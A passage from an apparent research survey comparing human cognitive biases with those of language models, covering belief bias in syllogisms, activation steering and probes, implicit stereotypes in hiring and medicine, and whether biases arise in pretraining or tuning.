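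Their score isn't comparable with that of Bertolazzi and colleagues because it averages two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. A model that called every argument valid would get all the valid ones right and all the invalid ones wrong. It would score 50 out of 100 on this measure, although content had no influence on its answers, and 0 on Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a general tendency to favour one answer.

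Steering with a fixed strength didn't help two of the models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, when the prompt had no worked examples. Valentino and colleagues found that steering one way generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, while steering the other way improved it on invalid ones. They therefore developed a method that chooses which way to steer for each argument. It finds the training arguments with the most similar hidden states and steers towards "valid" if most of those were valid, and towards "invalid" otherwise. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 78% to 93%, and the score fell from 17.5 to 4.0.

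This method gives the model a verdict derived from labelled examples, so it partly replaces the model's judgement instead of freeing it from the influence of content. Still, it suggests that the hidden states contained more information about validity than the answers did, which would fit a model that has the logical competence but doesn't always use it. The fixed steering directions carried over unevenly to ProntoQA, another deduction test. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points in Llama 3.2 1B and 2.8 points in Qwen2.5 7B, but fell by 10 points in Gemma 2 9B.

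Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, came closer to testing the role of believability itself. Removing a believability direction from Qwen3-8B eliminated its content effect on a set of 40 syllogisms and raised accuracy from 97.5% to 100%, a difference of one correct answer. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper from a competition on separating form from content, warns that the competition's data and metrics may not reliably distinguish a real content effect from noise.

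Cho and Kweon also tried steering with a validity direction, on a different task involving fallacies. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with 82% accuracy, but steering along the direction changed the results no more than steering along a random direction. They sorted their examples by whether the conclusion was labelled valid, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted theirs by the model's answers. This difference may explain why only Bertolazzi and colleagues found a direction that controlled the answers, but the tasks and models also differed, and many of Cho and Kweon's labels were unreliable.

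### The bias shrinks, but the overlap stays

Chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect in the models' answers. The content-effect score fell from 0.348 to 0.095 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to less than 0.02 in Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-32B was an exception, scoring about 0.06 with and without chain of thought. With chain of thought, scores across the ten models ranged from −0.006 to 0.147. However, the cosine similarity between the models' representations of validity and plausibility did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.625).

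This p-value means that if chain of thought had no effect on the cosine, a difference at least as large as the observed one would still turn up about 62% of the time. It doesn't mean the cosines are equal. The Mann–Whitney U test also treats the two sets of cosines as independent, although the same models appear in both. A paired test might have detected a smaller change.

Cho and Kweon point out that a non-significant difference in their small sample limits how large an effect could be but doesn't show that there is none. To support a claim of no difference, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that limit. Klein used such a test to establish which of his probes were equally accurate to within 0.01.

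In the regression, prompts that asked for a chain of thought had content-effect scores 0.188 lower than prompts with the same cosine that asked for an immediate answer. The score rises by 0.557 per unit of cosine, so the cosine would have to drop by 0.34, for example from 0.60 to 0.26, to produce a fall of that size on its own. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosines for both kinds of prompt lay between 0.53 and 0.64, so chain of thought can't have lowered them by more than 0.11, which corresponds to a fall of 0.06 in the score. The score actually fell by 0.25 in Qwen2.5-32B, so on this estimate a lower cosine accounts for no more than about a quarter of the improvement.

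The result also makes it unlikely that contamination is the main source of the overlap, though it may still have inflated the regression. With a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B made so few mistakes that plausible conclusions were about equally common among the arguments it called valid (53%) and those it called invalid (49%). A validity direction computed from such balanced groups should pick up little plausibility, yet it overlapped with the plausibility direction about as much as before.

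Where the researchers measured the hidden state may matter more. By the last token before the answer, a model that has written out its reasoning has usually settled on a verdict, and a late layer may mostly encode which word comes next. Two experiments show how easily a direction can capture the answer instead of the judgement behind it:

- Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, extracted directions just before models chose whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, with each option labelled by a letter. After they reassigned the letters, steering favoured the old letter more than the old meaning, mainly in later layers. On another dataset, steering followed the meaning.
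- Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that never recognised contradictions. Late-layer steering raised its accuracy on those problems from 0% to 100%. When they applied the same vector to problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector made the model answer "contradiction" there too.

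The validity and plausibility directions might therefore overlap because "valid" and "true" are related words. That overlap would exist regardless of how the model reached its answer, and it would explain neither the bias nor its disappearance. To test this, researchers could use arbitrary answer words, such as "blue" for valid and "green" for invalid, swapped in half the prompts. If the directions still had a cosine near 0.6, the overlap would not be due only to the answer words.

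The overlap could also be a real representational bias that written reasoning keeps from affecting the answer. In that case, the representational analogy could survive even though the answers are almost unbiased. If the reasoning is correcting the bias, the bias should return when the model has to answer at once, and it does. The model should also lean towards "valid" after reading a believable conclusion, before its reasoning corrects the lean. Measurements at the last token can't show whether this happens, and Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest tracing both representations through the whole chain of thought.

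### Two processes in people

Dual-process theory, the most influential explanation of the human content effect, holds that a fast, intuitive process favours believable conclusions and that a slower, deliberate process can apply logic and override it. Some evidence suggests that applying logic takes effort. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* reports that people did worse on syllogisms while generating random numbers, and that people with more working memory did better.

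To support the theory, Bertolazzi and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies from 2000 and 2014 that link the two kinds of reasoning to different parts of the brain. *Neural Correlates of Belief-Bias Reasoning as Predictors of Critical Thinking* describes an early study of this kind. The right inferior prefrontal cortex was active when people suppressed the bias, and the ventral medial prefrontal cortex was active when they answered according to their beliefs. But *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* questions whether functional magnetic resonance imaging is fast enough to reveal much about the fast process.

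In both people and models, more deliberation goes with less bias, so a model's immediate answers resemble the fast process of dual-process theory and its chain of thought resembles the slow one. But the theory also describes a conflict in which one process holds back the other, and two overlapping directions at a single token don't show a conflict. Earlier work described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) comes closer to showing one. It found a circuit for syllogistic reasoning that other attention heads carrying beliefs about the world could contaminate.

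The overlap fits a rival account of human reasoning better. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias*, argue that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to call any argument valid, without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. They interpret activity in the inferior frontal cortex the same way. Overlapping directions would produce this shift by moving every argument with a believable conclusion towards "valid". Qwen2.5-32B's immediate answers largely follow the pattern, since plausibility doubled how often it answered "valid" but hardly changed its accuracy. But other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, such as a shift that happens only when the model selects its answer word.

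### A sensible summary of the training text?

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from the training data. Most valid arguments that people write down have true premises, and therefore true conclusions, so models may learn to associate validity with truth.

The association between validity and true conclusions is useful to a reader who can't work out the logic. Suppose half the arguments in a body of text are valid, and 95% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones have true conclusions. An argument with a true conclusion then has a 61% chance of being valid, and one with a false conclusion has an 11% chance. Relying on the conclusion is a mistake only when the reader can judge the form directly, because form alone determines validity.

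This would explain the chain-of-thought result without assuming two competing systems. Written reasoning gives the model better evidence about the argument's form, so the conclusion's truth affects the answer less. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the association between validity and truth remains and their directions still overlap.

Using believability as a sensible cue to validity could still be a human-like mechanism, since the valid arguments people meet also mostly have true conclusions, and people may rely on the same cue. To test how people and models use it, researchers could first replace the terms with made-up words and measure how hard each of the 64 forms is without help from content. If people and models use believability when the logic is too hard, it should matter most on the forms that each finds difficult. If it instead shifts their judgements however clear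 the logic is, it should affect easy forms too, at least when researchers measure confidence as well as the final answer.

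## When answers and hidden states disagree

Researchers can record both a language model's answers and its hidden states, so they can check how far the answers reveal the hidden states. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did this for word meanings in *From Associations to Activations*. They tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns, in more than 17.5 million trials.

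### Asking a model how words are related

In the forced-choice task, the model received a cue word with 16 other words and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue had 313 trials, so it appeared with every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model received only the cue and wrote five associated words, repeating this 126 times per cue. Each task gave about 600 responses per cue.

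Two cues count as similar in behaviour if they attract many of the same responses. They count as similar in the hidden states if the cosine between their states is high. Representational similarity analysis then asks whether the two measures rank pairs of words alike. With three words and invented similarities, it looks like this:

| Pair | Hidden states | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|---|
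| dog, cat | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| dog, bridge | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| cat, bridge | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Correlation with hidden states** | | **0.89** | **0.24** |

In the real data, the average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to how the tasks collect responses. In forced choice, all cues draw on the same 5,000 words, so any two are easy to compare. In free association, a model might answer "dog" with "leash" and "bark", and "wolf" with "howl" and "pack". The two cues then share no responses and get a similarity of zero, even if their hidden states are close together.

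Free association matches the hidden states better for a word's closest relationships than it does overall. On average, about 18% of a word's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states were also among its five nearest in free association, compared with 20% in forced choice. *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms* proposes using models' free associations to measure implicit bias, with pairs such as "nurse" and "woman". The low overall correlation doesn't rule out this use, provided the associations are strong.

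Even forced choice reveals only part of a model's internal structure, since a correlation of 0.43 means that the two measures share about 18% of their variance. The average of the other seven models' hidden-state similarities had a much higher correlation with the model's own, at 0.74, so it was a better guide to how the model organises nouns than the model's answers to 1.5 million questions.

The experiment measured no bias and made no comparison with people, so it doesn't belong in any cell of the two-by-two table of answers and internal structure. Schiekiera and colleagues also acknowledge that it is purely correlational, and two systems can have a high similarity score even if they work differently. But the experiment shows the risk of inferring the table's row from its column, even when both measurements come from the same model.

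### From reaction times to word lists

Stereotypes are the best-studied case in which a bias appears in one kind of measurement but not another. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words into categories by pressing one of two keys. Many people who express egalitarian views are faster when, for example, words for men share a key with science words and words for women share one with humanities words.

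Psychologists disagree about what this shows. Apsel and Jones (2026) write in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that people's implicit and explicit biases are only weakly correlated, and that implicit bias may reflect statistical patterns in the environment more than personal prejudice. Language is one source of such patterns. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* describes how words for women tend to occur near words for nursing, and words for men near words for doctors. Many similar patterns appear in children's books and television programmes.

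Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, showed that a program can pick up these associations from text alone. They used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence it appears in. There were no reaction times to measure, so they used cosines:

s(w) = (average cosine of w with words in set A) − (average cosine of w with words in set B)

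Suppose "physics" has an average cosine of 0.40 with words for men and 0.30 with words for women, while "poetry" has 0.20 and 0.35. The differences give scores of 0.10 and −0.15, so physics leans towards men by 0.25 relative to poetry. Caliskan and colleagues used this kind of measure to reproduce a range of results from the human test. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the score mixes explicit and implicit bias. A sentence that openly disparages women in physics could change the score in the same way as an incidental association.

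These results show an internal association but no behaviour to compare it with, because word embeddings don't answer questions. Chatbots do, and their developers train them to avoid stereotyped answers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of ambiguous questions in a standard test of stereotyping. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a list of words and asked them to write one of two labels, such as "boy" or "girl", after each word.

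In one example, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven school subjects, five of them from the arts and humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them sciences. Their score adds these two shares and subtracts 1, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a perfect split along stereotyped lines. On average, the models showed stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, and larger models tended to show stronger ones.

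The prompt makes the model choose a label for every word, so it can't answer "not enough info". It might also treat the stereotyped pairing as the intended answer. Bai and colleagues therefore tested decisions too. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. It gave less biased answers when asked about one person at a time.

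Association scores also predicted decisions, with each additional point multiplying the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list was already in its context when it made the decision. It may only have been staying consistent with that list.

Taken together, the answers suggest that these models belong in the left column of the table, since many people also reject stereotypes when asked directly but show them on indirect tests. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly, because the human test uses reaction times. The row remains open because they couldn't read GPT-4's hidden states and used separate embedding models from OpenAI as a proxy. The correlation between the two measures was 0.36 across prompts and 0.72 after averaging by stereotype, but no experiment tested whether the embeddings' associations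 affect GPT-4's answers. The conflict in this study is between direct and indirect answers, not between answers and hidden states.

### Gender stereotypes after a chain of thought

Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, did examine the models' internals. They gave five open models questions about gender with three possible answers: a stereotyped one, its opposite, and a version of "cannot be determined", which was always correct. The models answered either at once or after a chain of thought. The table shows some of the clearest improvements and failures. A positive lean means stereotyped answers outnumbered their opposites.

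| Model and test | Correct, at once | Correct, after reasoning | Lean, at once | Lean, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, BBQ | 43.2% | 76.1% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B, BBQ | 64.5% | 94.8% | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| QwQ, SocioEconomicQA | 85.1% | 68.1% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| QwQ, StereoSet | 63.9% | 63.9% | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The lean score seems to count only answers in which the model took a side, because one model scored −1 on a test where it answered "cannot be determined" 99.9% of the time. If so, the stereotyped share of QwQ's wrong answers on StereoSet rose from about 67% to 85%, so chain of thought didn't reliably balance the answers. Wu, Nian and colleagues also warn in *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* that stereotyped reasoning steps can reinforce a biased conclusion.

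Reasoning had a more consistent effect on attention. In three models tested on StereoSet, Pearman and colleagues found clusters of attention heads that attended more to whichever option the model went on to choose, stereotyped or opposite. After a chain of thought, attention was more evenly divided overall, but the clusters remained active.

They also trained small neural networks as probes to predict from the hidden states which of the three answers the model would choose. Most probes were accurate with and without a chain of thought, including in layers where attention showed little bias. Pearman and colleagues conclude that gender bias remains in the hidden states and that reasoning corrects it only superficially. This would resemble the result on syllogisms, where chain of thought reduced the content effect but not the overlap between validity and plausibility.

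The probes don't establish that, because hidden states always contain information about the answer a model is about to give. A similar probe could predict whether a model will name Paris or Rome without revealing a bias towards either. Pearman and colleagues acknowledge that information may have leaked between the probes' training and test data. After reasoning, the probes became less accurate in two of the models but more accurate in the third, so the three models show no common effect.

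If the conclusion were right, the cases where reasoning balanced the answers would belong in the top right cell, where the model has an internal bias that a later step corrects. The evidence for this is correlational, and it concerns the choice of answer more than gender. A better test would use only questions that the model answered with "cannot be determined". Researchers could train a probe for gender stereotypes on other text, check whether these questions still moved the hidden states towards the stereotyped option, and then block the correction to see whether the stereotyped answer returns.

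### Stored information or a dormant bias?

Some would say that an association is not a bias unless it affects behaviour. A model may encode the fact that most nurses are women and still answer "cannot be determined" when asked which of two people is the nurse. On this view, the association is only stored information, because it never alters a judgement. Relatedly, Bai and colleagues say that a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise stereotypes.

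The usual reply is that no test can show that an association *never* affects behaviour, since it may have no effect on one set of prompts but appear on another. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found this contrast in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which they describe in *Aligned but Blind*. After its developers had tuned it to behave acceptably, the model endorsed statements linking "black" with guilt, weapons and other negative things only 8% of the time, down from 50%. But when it had to match words with "black" and "white" itself, it gave the negative ones to "black" 91% of the time, up from 64%.

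Sun and colleagues suspected that the tuned model was reading the two words as colours. They took its hidden states for "black" and "white" from the matching task and patched them into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. In a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, this made "colour" a more likely answer. With names typical of Black and white Americans, "race" became more likely. The names also lowered the large model's rate of biased matches to 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance.

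Sun and colleagues then replaced the small model's hidden states for the two words with states from the phrase "Race: black and white", which cut biased matches from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and did little after layer 18. Training the model to treat the words as racial terms cut the rate to 42.4%. They think the model's safety training takes effect once it represents race.

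This causal evidence places the black and white matches in the bottom left cell, where only the behavioural analogy holds. The answers look like a human racial stereotype, but the model produces them while treating the words as colours, which already have good and bad connotations in ordinary language. The result is weakened by the lack of a comparison with states from an unrelated phrase, which might also have brought the 97% rate closer to chance. The small model also gave biased answers to 61% of the explicit questions, so the intervention wasn't on a model that passes the direct test.

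Hiring decisions provide a clearer case of bias resurfacing. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs that differed only in signs of race and gender, and told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models were nearly unbiased. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications that didn't reveal the bias.

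Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using a separate set of artificial scenarios. They then set every candidate's position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averaged 2 and the other 6, every candidate would get a 4. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in all cases and usually below 1. These positions therefore affected the answers, and directions found in one kind of text worked on a very different kind.

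However, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. This is the opposite of the pattern in a well-known study of American employers, and of GPT-4's tendency to recommend Black candidates for lower-status jobs. These results belong in the bottom right cell. The models' sensitivity to race and gender resurfaced, but not in the way the human stereotype predicts, and the direction of the effect depended on the task.

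The evidence from medicine is closer to the human pattern. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* adapts Bai and colleagues' tests to clinical decisions and reports that about 66% of valid decisions followed the discriminatory pattern, compared with the 50% expected without bias. In one example, ChatGPT-4o had to choose which of two patients, one Black and one white, would follow treatment better. It chose the white patient, although the prompt gave no information about how either had behaved. The study describes implicit biases as "not inert", but its evidence comes only from answers, so it can't show which internal associations were responsible.

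Pearman and colleagues suggest another way a bias could resurface. They think models recognise older tests and have learned to answer "cannot be determined" on them. As evidence, they report that openly biased statements appeared only in reasoning about SocioEconomicQA, the one test released after all five models' training data ended. Yet in their results, four of the five models answered correctly more often on this test than on the older StereoSet, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

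The reply to the objection is therefore a valid warning, but it doesn't show that every stored association is a bias. Someone who claims that an association is dormant should say which prompts would bring it back into the model's answers, and show that the same internal structure is responsible when it returns. If it doesn't affect the answers across many realistic prompts, "stored information" is a better description than "bias".

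### What carries over to errors of judgement

These studies concern stereotypes. Anchoring and framing effects may be less likely to exist in a model's hidden states without showing in its answers. Developers train models not to give stereotyped answers, which can make the answers appear less biased than the hidden states. They probably put much less effort into training models to ignore irrelevant numbers.

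The two kinds of bias also differ in what the model stores before it reads a prompt. A model can already associate women with nursing, but before it reads the marketing manager's brief it has no bias towards 87%, only ways of combining numbers in a prompt with an estimate. Content effects are closer to stereotypes, since they depend on what the model has already learned about dogs and canines.

The lesson about test conditions does apply to anchoring. Karvonen and Marks's models were fair on short, plain prompts but unfair on longer, realistic ones, and a model that ignores a number from a wheel of fortune could likewise anchor in a more realistic setting. Before concluding that the model doesn't anchor, researchers could put an anchor in a long budget report, where nothing marks it as a test.

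### The shrinking distance between distant years

In one case, answers and hidden states both seem to follow a human pattern. According to the Weber–Fechner law, people notice a given difference less as the things they are comparing get larger. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models treat years similarly, with the present as the starting point. Twelve models rated the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a million ratings each.

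For two years i and j on the same side of a reference year R, the predicted distance is

d = |log|R − i| − log|R − j||

With R set to 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is log 20 − log 10, or about 0.69 using natural logarithms. The distance between 1615 and 1625 is log 410 − log 400, or about 0.025. The later ten-year gap is therefore 28 times as large as the earlier one. This formula fitted most models' ratings better than two alternatives, one based on the logarithms of the years and one on how many digits differ. When the prompt called the years "numbers", the formula based on the logarithms of the years fitted best for most models.

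Li and colleagues then looked for the pattern at three levels:

- **Neurons.** Between 0.7% and 1.7% of the neurons in the token-by-token blocks responded more strongly to a number labelled as a year. In several models, the average activity of the most selective ones was lowest near the present and rose roughly logarithmically in both directions. In the best layer of Qwen2.5-72B, distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variation for past years.
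- **Representations.** Linear probes could read the plain logarithmic distance in early layers. The distance relative to 2025 became easier to read in later ones, especially in the Qwen models.
- **Training data.** Li and colleagues used three embedding models as a stand-in for the training text. In all three, distant years clustered together, and future years were especially similar to one another.

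This appears to belong in the top left cell, where both analogies hold, but the evidence linking the internal measures to the ratings is only correlational because Li and colleagues didn't change any neurons or hidden states. They also didn't test people. They set the reference year to 2025 because estimating it from the ratings gave results they couldn't interpret, and a separate method put it anywhere from 2010 to 2024 in the five models where it was fairly clear.

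The compression isn't obviously an error either, since there is no correct answer to how similar 1615 and 1625 are. People have written less text that distinguishes 1615 from 1625 than text that distinguishes 2005 from 2015, so a model that learned only from text could rate the earlier pair as more alike. Li and colleagues accept that the text contributes to the compression, but their embedding models can't separate its contribution from the network's, because those models are also neural networks trained on text.

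Researchers could test what causes the compression by stating in the prompt that the year is 2060. If the compression centres on the year the model treats as the present, this should move the point where it rates neighbouring years as most different. If the compression reflects how much people have written about each year, that point should stay where it is. Researchers could also shift the activity of the year-selective neurons and ask for the ratings again, to test whether those neurons affect them.

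## Where the biases come from

People and language models could come to share a bias through inheritance or convergence. In inheritance, the model learns the bias from text that people wrote. In convergence, people and the model develop it separately because they work under a similar constraint, such as having to read in order. For example, if both give too much weight to the first item in a list, the model might have learned this habit from human writing. Or it might have developed the habit because it also reads from the top, so everything it encodes later can depend on that first item.

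The two origins lead to different predictions about training.

| | Inheritance | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| When the bias appears | As the model learns from text that shows it | Before training, or once training sets a task where the constraint matters |
| Whether it needs biased text | Yes | No |
| What should remove it | Taking the human pattern out of the text | Lifting the constraint, for example by letting the model read in both directions |

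A bias can also have both origins. If reading in order leads people to favour early information, their writing will probably show it, and a model could pick up the bias both from that writing and from how it processes text.

### Copying a bias from a description

Language models may inherit human biases through little more than copying. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) described human behaviour to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B and then tested the models' own choices. One prompt introduced two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and reported that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show which currency people like better, because 12 is more than 11, but the models came to favour Tenits anyway.

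In another study, the models read one of three papers on loss aversion, which estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models' own loss aversion depended on the estimate they had read. However, the prompt told them to answer using only the information provided, which is close to asking them to show the bias. The models also read these descriptions in a prompt, so the experiments don't show that pretraining passes on biases in the same way.

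If models simply copied people, they should show the same biases in the same direction. Kraishan found this for anchoring, which averaged 0.163 across seven models, but framing averaged −0.336, the reverse of the human effect. Loss aversion also ran against the human direction in all seven models, though less reliably, as there were only five questions per bias. Malberg and colleagues had found a clear framing effect in the human direction, so the framing result depends on the questions or the models. Later training may also have overcorrected a bias that the models first learned from text.

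### Does tuning create biases or reveal them?

Tuning could be a second way that models pick up human biases. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that training models on human preferences may spread bias, because the people who supply the preferences are biased.

*Instructed to Bias* found that tuned models were mostly more biased than the pretrained models they came from. One of its tests measured the certainty effect, people's preference for a sure outcome over a risky one that is worth more on average. For example, many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, even though the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00 on this test. A version tuned on instructions scored 0.24, and a later one that also learned from human feedback scored 0.67. In Mistral-7B, instruction tuning raised the score from 0.03 to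 0.29.

The low scores before tuning don't prove that the bias was absent. In another test, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, and a model that ignores the content of the options can't be swayed by it. The untuned Mistral model provides stronger evidence. When the researchers added a few unrelated examples to the prompt, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, its certainty score rose to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's. Tuning may have taught Mistral how to answer such questions, which allowed an existing bias to show. The other untuned models' scores stayed low even with examples, so this explanation may not apply to them.

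### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky describe an experiment designed to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They chose two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had finetuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, while T5's developers had used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.

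Tuning changed the two models' belief bias in different ways. The scores below compare accuracy on arguments about real things with accuracy on equally valid or invalid arguments about made-up things.

| Arguments about real things | OLMo before tuning | OLMo after | T5 before tuning | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, with a believable conclusion | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Invalid, with an unbelievable conclusion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

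Believable content raised the tuned T5 model's score on valid arguments and lowered the tuned OLMo model's. It raised both models' scores on invalid arguments. OLMo may simply have answered "invalid" more often when an argument was about real things, which would make it get more valid arguments wrong and more invalid ones right, regardless of believability. Its 0.53 is therefore weak evidence of a human-like belief bias.

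Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky then tuned each pretrained model separately on its own dataset and on the other model's. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the training examples. They tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases. The table shows average scores for five of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
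|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

In the first three rows, the scores depend mostly on the pretrained model and hardly change with the tuning data. The belief score was negative in all six OLMo models and positive in all six T5 models. The loss aversion score depends more on the tuning data, and was higher after Tulu-2 in both models. That could be a coincidence, because many biases were tested and the version of OLMo that its developers had tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.02.

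To compare all the biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which models lay close together. They used the silhouette score, which for each model is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other models in its group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when the grouping means nothing. The researchers also repeated the analysis with separate scores for 6,000 test scenarios, and again on six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had tuned.

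| How the models are grouped | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores | Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by pretrained model worked best every time. On the 32 bias scores, it did as well as an algorithm that could form any two groups. But models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, with average distances of 1.183 and 1.327. Chance also had a large effect on some biases. In OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, for example, the score for status quo bias was −0.53, −0.44 or 0.27, depending on the random seed.

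The experiment may also understate the effect of tuning. To save computing power, the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their T5 models tuned on Flan averaged 0.10 for belief bias and 0.11 for framing, while the original Flan-tuned model scored 0.50 and 0.44. Lighter tuning probably leaves more of the pretrained model's behaviour in place. However, the Llama 2 and Mistral models had full tuning, and their biases also grouped by pretraining.

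Even if pretraining matters most, the biases need not come from human text. "Pretraining" here covers every difference between the pretrained models, including their size and design. OLMo reads a prompt from left to right, whereas T5 reads it in both directions before answering. Llama 2 and Mistral both read from left to right, so reading direction can't explain their results, but they differ in other ways besides their training text. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to pretrain the same network on different text collections.

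### Is anchoring unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) make the boldest case for convergence in *Bias by Necessity*. They claim to prove that anchoring and primacy (the extra influence of early information) are unavoidable in any model that reads from left to right. Their argument starts from the fact that each token in such a model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If each of three tokens divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it, the first receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 units of attention in total, the second 0.83 and the third 0.33.

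They extend this into a general rule that earlier positions always receive more attention. But their proof works only if later tokens attend equally to the positions being compared, which their assumptions don't guarantee. Suppose the first token attends only to itself, the second gives 0.1 of its attention to the first and 0.9 to itself, and the third gives 0.1 to the first, 0.8 to the second and 0.1 to itself. The first token then receives a total attention of 1.2, and the second receives 1.7.

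The theorem about primacy has a more basic problem: it shows only that for some input, changing the order changes the output. That would also be true of a model that favoured the most recent information, or of any model that can tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The theorem also assumes that the output depends on position, which is already most of its conclusion.

For anchoring, Wu, Guo and Yiu argue that if a model attends to the anchor, its answer must contain some information about the anchor. This doesn't follow, because later layers can ignore or cancel what attention copied. A model that always answered "50%" could attend to the anchor in every layer, and its answer would still contain no information about it. Even if an answer did contain such information, that wouldn't prove anchoring, because an estimate that always moved away from the anchor would contain it too.

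Wu, Guo and Yiu also calculate a minimum for this information in a typical model. They multiply 32 layers by an average attention of 0.05 and by 2 nats of information per layer, which gives 3.2 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) But a "yes" or "no" answer can carry at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The same limit applies to any question with two possible anchors, because there are only two possibilities to distinguish. They call their figure an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it can't be a guaranteed minimum, because it is more than four times the maximum.

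Their last theorem concerns removing primacy by averaging a model's answers over every possible order of the input, which takes n! runs for n items, or about 3.6 million for ten. That count is correct for this method, but it doesn't rule out methods that need less computation, such as a different design. Averaging also takes few runs for short lists, since two answer options have only two orders. And it wouldn't remove anchoring, because the anchor would still be present in every order.

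Reading in order may still affect anchoring, even though the proofs fail. Wu, Guo and Yiu also tested 12 language models with an anchor in one of eight positions, and found that the anchor had less influence the later it appeared in the text. But the dataset swap gives some evidence that reading order isn't the main cause, since T5, which reads prompts in both directions, anchored more than OLMo on average with either tuning dataset.

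### The human experiments

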